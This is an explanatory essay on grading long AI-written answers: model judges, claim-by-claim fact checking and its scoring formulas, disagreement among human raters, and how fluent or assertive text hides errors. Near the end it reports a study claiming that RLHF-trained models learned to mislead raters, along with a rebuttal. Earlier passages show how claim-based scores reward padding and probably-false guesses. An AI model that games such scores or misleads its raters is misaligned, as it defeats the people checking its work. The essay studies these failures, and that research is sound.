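Even one-paragraph answers can be hard to grade. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) collected 7,323 comparisons between paragraph-length answers to 1,618 questions in English and Chinese. They chose pairs of similar quality and gave the graders a reference answer that experts had checked. Three people with doctorates agreed with the correct verdicts 79.9% of the time. The best automatic method in the main comparison, a model judge based on o1-mini, agreed 60.9% of the time, and GPT-5 later reached 62.5%. Always choosing the longer answer would have scored 47.7%.

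These accuracies are close to those on LongJudgeBench, although its outputs are many times longer. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the similar results suggest that small differences in quality can make grading as hard as length does. When Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two judges, the most common were failing to pick out the key points and failing to penalise irrelevant or false material. Both are errors in deciding what matters, and a judge can make them on a short text too.

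Scores are higher on Long-form RewardBench. Its outputs average about 3,000 tokens, and the best grader scored 74.9%, even though most items require it to find the best of four answers. But models supplied the correct verdicts for all except the mathematics questions. GPT-4o wrote the criteria and scored the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen answer was clearly better than the other three. Chen and colleagues object that this is circular, because a judge can score well by sharing the biases of the models that made the labels. The confirmation step also removes close calls, which are what make LFQA-E hard. In all five categories, the chosen answers are longer on average than the rejected ones, which would favor a judge biased toward longer answers.

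Long-form RewardBench is more useful for comparing ways of grading. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 73.6% of the time when it chose the best answer from a set, but only 40.8% of the time when it scored each answer separately. Huang and colleagues attribute such drops to tied scores, which they count as errors. In LFQA-E, judges comparing two answers could declare a tie but rarely did. On pairs that people had called equal, the best judge agreed only 9.2% of the time in English and 14.6% in Chinese. The form of grading can therefore make a judge report too many ties or too few.

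How well automatic scores match human ratings also depends on the type of question. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, compared the two on 2,079 long answers. A version of ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, had a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings on factual questions based on Wikipedia, but −0.08 on open-ended questions from a public forum. Word-overlap measures also tended to give longer answers lower scores, whereas the model judges showed no significant length bias. The answers were paragraphs, so that result may not hold for reports of 10,000 tokens.

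### How people cope

People also miss faults, even in short texts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared online workers' ratings of news summaries with those of three developers of summarisation systems, and treated the developers' ratings as correct. By the developers' ratings, 9.6% of the summaries were unfaithful to the article. The workers caught only 17% of these, and only 8% of the summaries they flagged were unfaithful, which is no better than flagging summaries at random.

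Overall agreement can hide this failure. A grader who approved every summary would have been right about faithfulness 90% of the time while catching none of the unfaithful ones. GPT-4 did much better than the workers, catching 71% of the unfaithful summaries, but it caught only 48% of the incoherent ones.

There is little direct evidence on how length affects human graders. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge a model's answers to reasoning questions. The participants recognised an estimated 25% of short wrong answers, 54% of medium-length ones and 31% of long ones. But the longest answers had only 150 words, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

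Long answers take time to grade. Graders in LFQA-E took about 7 minutes to compare two paragraphs. In the human study for *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on training small models to write long stories, two graders averaged between 8 and 15 minutes per piece. Their combined scores had a reliability of 0.54, where 1 means that differences between graders add no noise. This implies a reliability of about 0.37 for a single grader. They agreed more about whether a story fulfilled the request (0.69) than about style.

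Careful reading is also expensive. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for the RealDR labels, which required at least 1,280 gradings of reports of about 10,000 tokens each. That is less than $1.80 per grading, so some graders may have read quickly. They concentrated on structure, presentation and bias, and did not check every fact. People may not be the best graders of facts, though. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), model judges with fact-checking tools reached the correct verdict on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. The paper suggests time limits and fatigue as possible reasons.

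The experts behind DR-Bench agreed with each other 68% of the time, so the judges' average accuracy of 71% with a rubric may be closer to the practical limit than it looks. The two figures may not be directly comparable, though, because the judges had to match the average of three experts rather than a single expert.

Many studies don't report enough to make even this rough comparison. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long outputs. Among those that gave the number of graders, the median was three. Only 46% of all the papers reported how much the graders agreed, and about half described the instructions the graders had received. If such a paper reports that a model judge matches its human graders 60% of the time, readers often can't tell whether a second group of people would have matched them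 more often.

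## Can a long answer be graded claim by claim?

A grader who can't reliably judge a long answer as a whole can split it into short factual claims and check each one. Each claim should be either true or false, so the grader can mark it like an item in a standard test. This gives a useful measure of factual accuracy, though the result depends on how a program splits the text and where it looks for evidence. It is a much weaker measure of whether the claims together make a good answer.

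### From sentence to score

Suppose Ana Reyes's briefing on the sea wall contains the sentence "It will cost the town $12 million and last 50 years, so the committee should approve it." A claim checker, which is usually a language model connected to a search engine, would process it in six steps:

1. Split the text into claims: "It will cost the town $12 million", "It will last 50 years" and "The committee should approve it".
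2. Make each claim understandable alone, by replacing "it" with "the proposed sea wall" and naming the town. The instructions in *FactReasoner* (2025) also tell the model to leave false statements as they are, since correcting them would hide the errors that the later steps should find.
3. Drop what cannot be checked. The third claim is a recommendation, so it goes.
4. Retrieve evidence, either from a fixed collection such as the town's engineering surveys or from the web.
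5. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Suppose the surveys confirm the 50 years but put the cost at $14 million.
6. Combine the labels. The evidence supports one claim of two, so the sentence scores 50%.

The recommendation is the part that Reyes will act on, and it has no effect on the score.

### Three systems that set the pattern

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to short biographies. It defined an atomic fact as a short sentence conveying one piece of information, and scored each biography by its precision, the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports. Whole sentences were too coarse to grade, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

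People first checked the facts by hand, using Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. When two people checked the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the model. An automated version then estimated these scores with an error of less than 2%, which made it possible to grade 6,500 more biographies that would have cost an estimated $26,000 to check by hand.

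Min and colleagues say the score assumes that checking a fact against the source gives an undisputed answer, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the combination roughly meets the first and third assumptions. Each assumption would be harder to meet in a briefing that weighs competing forecasts of erosion.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the method to other subjects with SAFE, which checks claims through Google searches, and LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics. SAFE rewrites each claim to stand alone and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, but it assumes that the rest can be checked. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE extracted claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number".

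VeriScore extracts only claims about events or states that evidence could plausibly confirm or refute, and ignores advice, fiction and opinion. It processes each sentence together with its neighbours, so it can replace pronouns with the names they refer to without a separate rewriting step. The VeriScore paper reports that three raters preferred its extracted claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements, but the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of SAFE's worst claims.

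### How the target K rewards length

Precision alone favours a short, cautious answer, since a model can score 100% by stating one fact it is sure of. Measuring recall would correct this, but nobody can list every fact that a good long answer should contain. SAFE and VeriScore therefore use a target number of supported claims, K. If an answer has C claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

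precision P = S/C, recall at K: R = min(S/K, 1), and F1 at K = 2PR/(P + R).

F1 at K is zero if S is zero. Suppose K is 64. An answer with 32 of 40 claims supported has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.50, so it scores 0.62. An answer with 10 of 10 supported has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.16, and scores 0.27. A different K can reverse the order:

| K | 32 of 40 claims supported | 10 of 10 claims supported |
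|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 128 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The short answer scores higher when K is 12 or less, and the long one does when K is 13 or more. Once an answer has K supported claims, extra material can raise its score only by raising precision.

When an answer has fewer supported claims than the target, the formula simplifies to 2S/(C + K), which rewards guessing. An extra claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The long answer in the example scores 0.62, so it would gain from any claim with a better than 31% chance. Adding 24 claims, of which the evidence supports only 12, would raise its score to 0.69 while lowering its precision from 80% to 69%. A model trained to maximise this score could learn to include claims that are probably false.

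Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models produced in each domain, which ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot conversations to 32 for LongFact. A model's score therefore depends on which other models are in the test, as a win rate does. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours longer outputs. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5, down from 56.0 for an earlier version, and they attribute the drop to the later version's answers being about half as long.

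K is less arbitrary when the task specifies the content. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives the model a list of claims to include and sets K to the length of that list. For an open request like Reyes's, K only counts supported claims, so ten facts about the history of sea walls raise recall as much as ten facts about her town's budget.

### How accurate the checkers are

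Newer systems differ mainly in how much text they check at once and how much they search. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps sentences whole and maps which people, places and things each one connects. If the map is simple, it checks the sentence in one go. If the map is complicated, it checks the connections one by one and runs a new search for any that remain uncertain.

SAFE, VeriScore and ElementCheck were compared on sentences from three collections with known labels. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a system's accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences, on which guessing would score 50%. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, SAFE scored 53.5%, VeriScore 64.5% and ElementCheck 64.8%. ElementCheck reached 70.4% with the larger Qwen3-235B. On the sentences that both VeriScore and ElementCheck had judged, the two were statistically indistinguishable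 at separating supported from unsupported sentences, but ElementCheck was better at telling contradicted sentences from merely unproven ones.

Searching again mattered more than collecting more results at the start. In one test, adding a second search for uncertain parts helped the checker catch 52% of unsupported sentences, up from 16%, but it also accepted fewer supported sentences, 89% instead of 95%.

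Research reports are harder to check, because the evidence for a claim may be spread over a whole paper. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 sentences from such reports. SAFE was right 55.9% of the time and VeriScore 52.5%, both below the roughly 60% that a checker would get by always answering "supported". Both checkers relied mostly on the short extracts that a search engine displays, and often missed support that existed. The agent DeepFact-Eval, which retrieves documents and asks follow-up questions about their details, reached 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5.

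The labels may favour this agent. Experts wrote the first set, then revised it over three rounds in which AI agents challenged their verdicts, and two of the three agents were versions of DeepFact-Eval. But DeepFact-Eval also agreed with the existing labels about 82% to 85% of the time on two datasets that other teams built, so its high accuracy is probably not just a product of the revisions.

The revisions were necessary because the experts were unreliable on their own. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the others, and about four in five of these hidden claims were deliberately false. Specialists with doctoral-level training judged 60.8% of these correctly when working alone, and 90.9% by the last round of reviewing the agents' evidence.

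Checking claims carefully is expensive. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

### Unstable splitting and padding

Even a perfect checker would give the same answer different scores if it were split into claims differently. When Wang and colleagues ran several systems on the same answers, SAFE produced an average of 94 claims per answer, VeriScore 34 and FastFact 17. With K fixed at 64, a flawless answer of average length would score 1.00 with SAFE's splitting, 0.69 with VeriScore's and 0.42 with FastFact's. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) also found that the same biographies received different FActScores under different splitting methods.

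The claims can still be faithful to the text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that a reader could not understand without the rest of the answer. The larger problem is deciding what counts as one claim. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from a passage about Longwood House and its Napoleon museum, starting with "Longwood House is a place". If all four are true and the answer's only other claim is false, precision is 80%. Merging the four into one would reduce it to 50%.

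A model can raise its score under claim-by-claim grading by padding an answer with trivial truths or repeating a safe fact in new words. *Core* (2024) describes both problems and proposes counting only claims that are informative and distinct from one another. F1 at K still rewards padding, because padding raises both precision and recall until the answer contains K supported claims.

### Missing and conflicting evidence

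An unsupported claim is often unproven rather than false. Annotators working with Song and colleagues checked 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported.

This makes scores on obscure subjects hard to interpret. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a collection of encyclopedia articles that models wrote from their own knowledge, includes an audit of 20,092 claims. As the subjects moved away from well-covered topics, the share of claims the audit confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, but the share it found false stayed below 2%. *LLMPEDIA* attributes the drop to a lack of outside evidence for the obscure facts the model knows. Some of the unconfirmed claims may also be false, but the audit can't determine how many.

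Separate labels at least show the reader which problem a low score reflects. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, tells its model judge to distinguish contradicted claims from those with too little material to judge, and not to count a failed search as a contradiction. The judge must also give separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the evidence as a whole does, since a report can cite the wrong page for a true statement.

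Sources can also disagree. If one survey predicts two metres of erosion and another predicts five, FActScore's method may count "Erosion will reach two metres" as supported because one document backs it. VeriScore would label the claim inconclusive and count it as unsupported. Reyes could not tell from either score that the experts disagree.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) labels each claim against each document separately. One of its measures is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. In the paper's example, each of an answer's six claims has at least one supporting document, so FActScore would give the answer 100%. However, four of those claims also have a contradicting document. A claim that acknowledges both positions can count as supported by both sets of documents, so an answer scores better on this measure if it reports the disagreement.

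With Gemini 3.5 Flash doing the labelling, the method was right about whether a conflict existed in 93% of 2,293 cases. Many of those conflicts were artificial, created by planting a false answer in a document. On questions where web pages contain real differences of opinion, it found 94% of the conflicts but wrongly reported one in 16% of the cases without any. The number of checks also grows quickly, with 150 claims and ten documents requiring 1,500 labels.

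### When true claims mislead

Splitting an answer into claims discards the relations between them. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give an example in which a man is violent towards his partner, and she then leaves him and goes out with someone else. If a summary says she went out with someone else before the violence, each claim is still true on its own, but the summary suggests that she provoked him.

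One test uses 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, along with misleading versions that a model wrote by changing the order of events. It measures how often a grader scores a correct summary above a misleading one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%, and GPT-4o-mini reached 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the source. A method that also checks the order of events improved on the other claim-based methods by more than eight points. A checker would need something similar for causes, comparisons and exceptions.

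Reasoning is harder to grade this way because the connection between claims may be the main point. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence stating that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation does not establish that one strengthened the other. Keeping the sentence whole preserves the link but makes a search less likely to find a page that confirms it. Similarly, a checker could confirm every cost and erosion figure in Reyes's briefing without testing whether the figures justify building the wall.

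### Giving important claims more weight

When every claim counts equally, a serious error can have little effect on the score of an answer that also contains many correct minor facts. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then write two altered versions of each answer, one with the most important information removed and one with it falsified. For example, a falsified answer about Geronimo's tribe might begin with "Sioux" instead of "Apache".

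On open-ended questions, the average FActScore was 83.6% for both the originals and the copies with the key information missing, and 78.8% for the copies with it falsified. The team then had GPT-4o mark which claims were vital to the question and calculated precision on those alone. On questions with a single answer, falsifying the key information lowered this score from 72.8% to 48.7%. Removing it had almost no effect, because precision only checks claims that are in the answer. Detecting omissions required a separate list of vital facts drawn from source documents. The share of those facts that an answer contained fell from 52.4% to 27.5% when the key information was missing.

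The improvement was much smaller on open-ended questions, where many claims can seem vital. Falsifying the key information lowered precision on vital claims by 7 points and ordinary FActScore by 5. Wanner and colleagues do not settle where more detailed weights should come from.

The points to grade can come from a reference answer. In *Judge Like Human Examiners*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o to split a reference answer into scoring points, each with a weight w of 3 for critical, 2 for moderate or 1 for minor. The model judge then gives the response a mark m for each point, which is 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage or 0 for none. The score is Σmw/Σw.

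One of their cases is a question about what guests think of a hotel's location. The reference has two critical points: the hotel is a peaceful place one block from a busy street, and the sights are within walking or biking distance. It also has a moderate point about convenience. The response puts the hotel two blocks from the street and doesn't mention biking, so it gets half marks on both critical points and full marks on the third. Critical points have a weight of 3 and moderate points a weight of 2, so the score is (1.5 + 1.5 + 2)/8 = 0.63. Equal weights would give 0.67.

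The wrong distance still earns half credit because this score measures coverage. A separate penalty is the summed weight of the points that a response contradicts, divided by the total weight of all points. The team's combined score includes coverage and an overall grade but not the penalty.

On most of the ten datasets, the coverage score matched a ranking of responses more closely than word overlap, checklists or overall grades did. The weights contributed little. Replacing them with equal weights on three of the datasets changed the correlation from 0.545 to 0.540 for financial questions, from 0.582 to 0.592 for meeting summaries and from 0.338 to 0.333 for questions about several documents. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing the response with specific points in a reference.

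GPT-4o also produced the rankings, so the results partly measure its agreement with itself. Two doctoral students agreed with more than 85% of a sample of the rankings, but Yu and colleagues had kept only responses ranked far apart, which are easier to order.

Scoring an answer against the points in a reference can detect an omission, which precision cannot, but only if the reference includes the missing fact. A response gets no credit for a sound argument that the reference lacks, and it loses nothing for a false statement on a subject the reference doesn't cover. Rubrics written by experts can allow for more than one good answer, but someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts.

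## What is the right score when competent people disagree?

Suppose two engineers, a member of the finance committee and Ana Reyes mark the same sea-wall briefing out of ten and give it 8, 7, 5 and 3. Evaluators usually average such marks, which here gives 5.75. Whether that average means anything depends on why the marks differ.

### Why raters disagree

The simplest cause of disagreement is carelessness. A rater who skims page seven will miss its contradiction with page two, and might give a different mark tomorrow. Unclear instructions can divide even careful raters. If the form asks only about "quality", one person may grade the engineering and another the prose. Expertise also varies, so the committee member may accept an erosion forecast that an engineer would recognise as wrong. People who read carefully, understand the form and know the subject may still differ in taste, or in how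 much flood risk they think the town should accept.

Remedies such as a second reading, a clearer form or a better-qualified rater can fix the first three causes of disagreement, but not a difference in taste or values, because in that case nobody has made a mistake.

Researchers can partly separate the causes of disagreement by collecting extra data. Items with an obvious answer expose carelessness. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, sometimes showed online workers a response to a different request. The workers rated it below the genuine response more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. If rewriting the instructions raises agreement, the old instructions probably caused some of the disagreement.

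Asking the same person twice measures how consistent their judgments are. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments, label each segment's function, and repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in every myth. The study had only one expert, but if someone else had produced the second set of labels, the differences would have looked like disagreement between two experts.

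Each rater's record is another clue. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies arguments with an unstated premise, labelled by five people. It treats votes that are unusual for the person who cast them as the most likely to be inconsistent. This is a reasonable guess about a large set of votes, but any single unusual vote could be a deliberate exception.

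### Noise or information

According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), people have usually built labelled datasets on the assumption that every item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise. Most researchers who explain how they settle disagreements still follow this assumption in practice. In the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed, the most common method was a majority vote, followed by averaging.

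Majority voting works well when the question has a correct answer. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. With five such raters, it is right about 94% of the time.

The opposing view is that disagreement is information. *What Majority Labels Hide* traces this view through earlier research. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the item. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, which random error alone would not explain. Plank calls this "human label variation", and Basile and colleagues argued that evaluations should take it into account. Proponents of perspectivism go further and try to preserve each rater's opinion instead of reducing them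 all to one label.

A majority vote behaves very differently when opinion is truly divided. Suppose 60% of qualified people would recommend building the sea wall and 40% would not. A randomly chosen panel of three would vote against the wall 35% of the time, and a panel of five 32% of the time. A very large panel would almost always favour the wall, but that would not show that the 40% were wrong.

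The main alternative to a majority label is to record the share of people who chose each answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses this share as the target that a model has to predict. The share distinguishes a comment that 55% of people call offensive from one that 95% do, although both have the same majority label. Averages can also hide disagreement that a publisher would want to know about. A story that ten readers all rate 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that five readers rate 5 and five rate 1.

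Patterns in the votes can show whether the disagreement is random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the effects of difficult items, individual raters' habits and relations between raters. In its case study, certain pairs of raters consistently agreed or consistently disagreed. Random mistakes wouldn't produce such a pattern, though a shared misreading of the instructions could.

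Keeping the full spread of ratings makes it harder to decide which of two systems is better. *STABLEVAL* (2026) points out that few existing methods aim for system rankings that stay stable when the raters vary. The traditional practice of looking for one answer is right for factual questions, but for questions of taste the spread is part of the result, provided the researchers have first removed careless ratings.

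### What Cohen's kappa measures

The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Some of it would occur even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. To calculate p_e, keep each rater's overall pass rate but imagine that they choose which items to pass at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for anything worse.

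Suppose two raters each mark 100 briefings as a pass or a fail and agree on 80 of them:

| | Each rater passes 50 | Each rater passes 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 40 | 70 |
| Both fail | 40 | 10 |
| Raters disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% |
| Kappa | 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 | 0.12/0.32 = 0.38 |

Kappa is lower in the second case because two raters who pass most briefings will often agree by chance. The difference matters if the purpose is to find bad briefings. When one rater fails a briefing, the other also fails it 80% of the time in the first case but only 50% of the time in the second.

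The number of possible answers also affects kappa. When Mei and colleagues tested their own coders on five papers, the coders agreed on 81% of the yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. On single-answer questions with several options, they agreed on only 69%, but kappa was 0.52, because chance agreement is less likely with more options.

Other statistics estimate chance agreement differently. Hosking and colleagues used one called Gwet's AC1, which ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer. Between the two cases in the table, AC1 would rise from 0.60 to 0.71, while kappa falls. An AC1 of 0.71 in one paper therefore doesn't indicate better agreement than a kappa of 0.38 in another.

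A low kappa means that one person's verdict doesn't predict another's well. Kappa can't distinguish between carelessness, a vague rating form and a real difference in values as the cause. It can also be low because nearly all the items deserve the same verdict.

The average of a large group's scores can be reliable even when individuals agree little. In *POLARIS*, individual graders of long stories had a reliability of only about 0.37, but the average of ten such graders would have a reliability of about 0.85. That average could rank the stories consistently, though it might not match any one grader's taste.

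Raters who share a blind spot can agree on the wrong answer, and raters can also agree on a total without agreeing on what produced it. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared two sets of human annotations that marked errors in the same summaries. The sets contained similar numbers of errors, 176 and 154, but the F1 score between them was only 0.20 when a match required overlapping passages and the same type of error. Ignoring the type of error raised it to 0.34.

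### What papers report about their raters

Readers need to know how a study collected its ratings before they can work out why raters disagreed. Mei and colleagues listed 20 details of that process, including the instructions, the number of raters, their background and the method for settling disagreements. They checked by hand which details each of the 284 papers they reviewed reported. They expected most studies to need 15 or 16. The median paper reported 7, only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20.

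Almost every paper named the qualities it evaluated, and 85% gave the number of outputs that people rated. But 29% reported nothing about who the raters were, and 65% didn't report where they were recruited. Among papers that described their raters, half used people they called domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used their own authors.

Agreement statistics appeared in 46% of the papers, and only 22% described a procedure for ensuring rating quality, such as training or a pilot study. None used a power analysis, which calculates beforehand how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The median sample was 170 outputs. With 170 independent pairwise choices, the margin of error is about ±7.5 percentage points, so a true preference of 55% could easily look like a tie.

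These figures probably make the field's reporting look better than it is, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a detail, however brief. A missing detail doesn't prove that the work was careless, and some studies don't need every detail. For example, an agreement statistic adds little when the raters discussed every item until they agreed. But if a paper reports a kappa of 0.4 and doesn't include the instructions given to raters, readers can't judge whether better instructions would have raised agreement.

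### Creative writing

Creative writing is a good test of whether taste can support a stable score. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese across eight genres, from poetry to advertising. An automated screen first removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request, so that the remaining differences would mostly be in quality and taste.

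Eleven raters with experience of judging creative work trained for eight hours and practised on 50 examples. They then scored each text from 0 to 3, where 3 meant original and fit for publication, 2 competent but predictable, 1 formulaic, and 0 fundamentally flawed. The team kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three raters favoured the same one and the scores differed by at least one point.

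Requiring two of three raters to agree is a weak filter. If three people gave both texts random scores from 0 to 3, at least two of them would favour the same text 63% of the time. The minimum gap makes the filter stricter. In English, the median score was 3 for the preferred texts and 2 for the others, so a typical pair contrasts an original piece with a competent one.

Because the filter removes the pairs on which good judges are most divided, the benchmark measures whether a model's preferences match those that trained raters share. That is useful, but a model with a perfect score could still be no help in choosing between two stories that experienced editors disagree about.

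Models did poorly even on the remaining pairs. Standard reward models, which give each text a score directly, chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, and model judges did so 53.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Three reward models that write out their reasoning first did better, averaging about 65% across the two languages. The 81.8% that Ying and colleagues cite for this type of model is the best one's score on the English pairs.

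Ying and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences mostly teaches models to detect objective errors. The low scores are consistent with this, but they would be easier to interpret alongside the accuracy of a new group of trained people. The pairs may also contain clues other than taste. Ying and colleagues describe the texts as matched for length, but in English the lengths of the preferred texts varied about three times as much as those of the others.

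*LitBench* (2025) instead measures quality by public votes. It collects stories from a Reddit forum with 18.9 million subscribers, where users write stories in response to prompts and upvote the ones they like. Ying and colleagues object that upvotes also depend on popularity and posting time. Their own eleven trained raters avoid that problem but can't represent what millions of readers enjoy. The two benchmarks could therefore rank stories differently and both be accurate for their own audiences.

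### Items with several defensible ratings

Even one person may find more than one rating reasonable for the same item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It can arise because an item lacks context or the instructions don't fully define a word such as "toxic". Most rating forms allow only one answer, which hides the indeterminacy.

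Suppose 40% of people think "toxic" is the only reasonable label for a comment, 30% think "not toxic" is, and 30% would accept either. If the last group has to choose and splits evenly, 55% of the answers will be "toxic". Now suppose a model judge, sampled many times, accepts the same labels in the same proportions but always answers "not toxic" when it would accept either. Only 40% of its answers will be "toxic". The majority labels differ, so a standard comparison counts this as a disagreement, even though the judge and the people accept the same labels.

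The forced answers also don't show how many people would have accepted both labels. A second comment would get the same 55% if 55% of people accepted only "toxic" and 45% accepted only "not toxic". This matters to a moderator who removes any comment that at least 60% of people would accept as toxic. The moderator should remove the first comment, which 70% would accept as toxic, but keep the second, which only 55% would.

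Guerdan and colleagues prove that we can infer which labels people would have accepted from their forced answers only if the form has an option for every combination of labels. In this example, it would be enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever both labels are reasonable. In a pairwise comparison, a clearly defined tie is enough. Otherwise, they recommend letting raters select every label they consider reasonable.

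They tested the effect on 11 rating tasks, with nine commercial models as candidate judges. When they chose the judge that agreed most with forced answers, it could perform as much as 31% worse than the one their method selected. In an earlier version of the analysis, with eight models, the best judge of toxicity ranked seventh by agreement with forced answers.

The human data contained only forced answers, so the team simulated which other labels people would have accepted, using a range of assumptions based on how the models behaved. The 31% therefore shows how much damage forced choice could do, but doesn't measure how much it usually does. The proposed remedy needs little extra data, since collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items corrected most of the problem in these simulations. However, it is more work for raters, who have to consider every label.

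For the sea-wall briefing, a rating form could ask both whether the recommendation is defensible and whether the rater agrees with it. Two advisers who would vote in opposite ways might both call the recommendation defensible.

### Can raters see errors in fluent writing?

Raters can also agree because the same thing misled them all. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either assertively or cautiously. Online workers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs. The workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though this doesn't establish which caused the other.

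Workers' first impressions on one criterion seemed to affect their ratings on others. They reported more factual errors in responses that belonged to a different request, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Separate overall ratings had a related weakness, because a factual error lowered them much less than a refusal to answer did.

The models in that experiment date from 2023, and the researchers who supplied the correct labels knew what they were testing. A later and more alarming result has partly failed to hold up. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to rate highly. After a model had this training, raters with a few minutes per item approved its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage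 points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the original paper's training. When they reran one of the question-answering experiments with the bugs fixed and a newer model, the result reversed, and training appeared to make the answers much more accurate. They do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. However, the original experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary training leads models to mislead people.

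The bugs don't explain the raters' errors before the training. On the questions about passages, raters had three minutes per item and already approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers they checked. Each question had only two possible answers, so they would have approved about half by guessing.

More recent studies suggest the difficulty remains. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators reading fluent, well-organised answers tended to skim, fill in gaps and explain away contradictions. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) looked for visible signs of error in 3,019 short, confident answers from a small model that runs on Apple devices. A program that used 15 features, such as length, hedging and readability, was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. They didn't test people, but their result suggests that a rater would have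 to check the facts, because the style is almost no help in spotting errors.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions, discuss some of them with an AI assistant and then change their answers if they wished. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong, 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which were statistically indistinguishable.

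These participants were taking advice and were told not to look anything up, so paid raters with access to sources may do better. Still, raters rarely learn whether their verdicts were right. There is now fairly broad evidence that people miss errors in fluent text, but the evidence about assertive wording in particular comes mainly from older models. A sensible precaution is to include some items with known answers and tell raters how they did on them.

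### Scales, choices and who should rate

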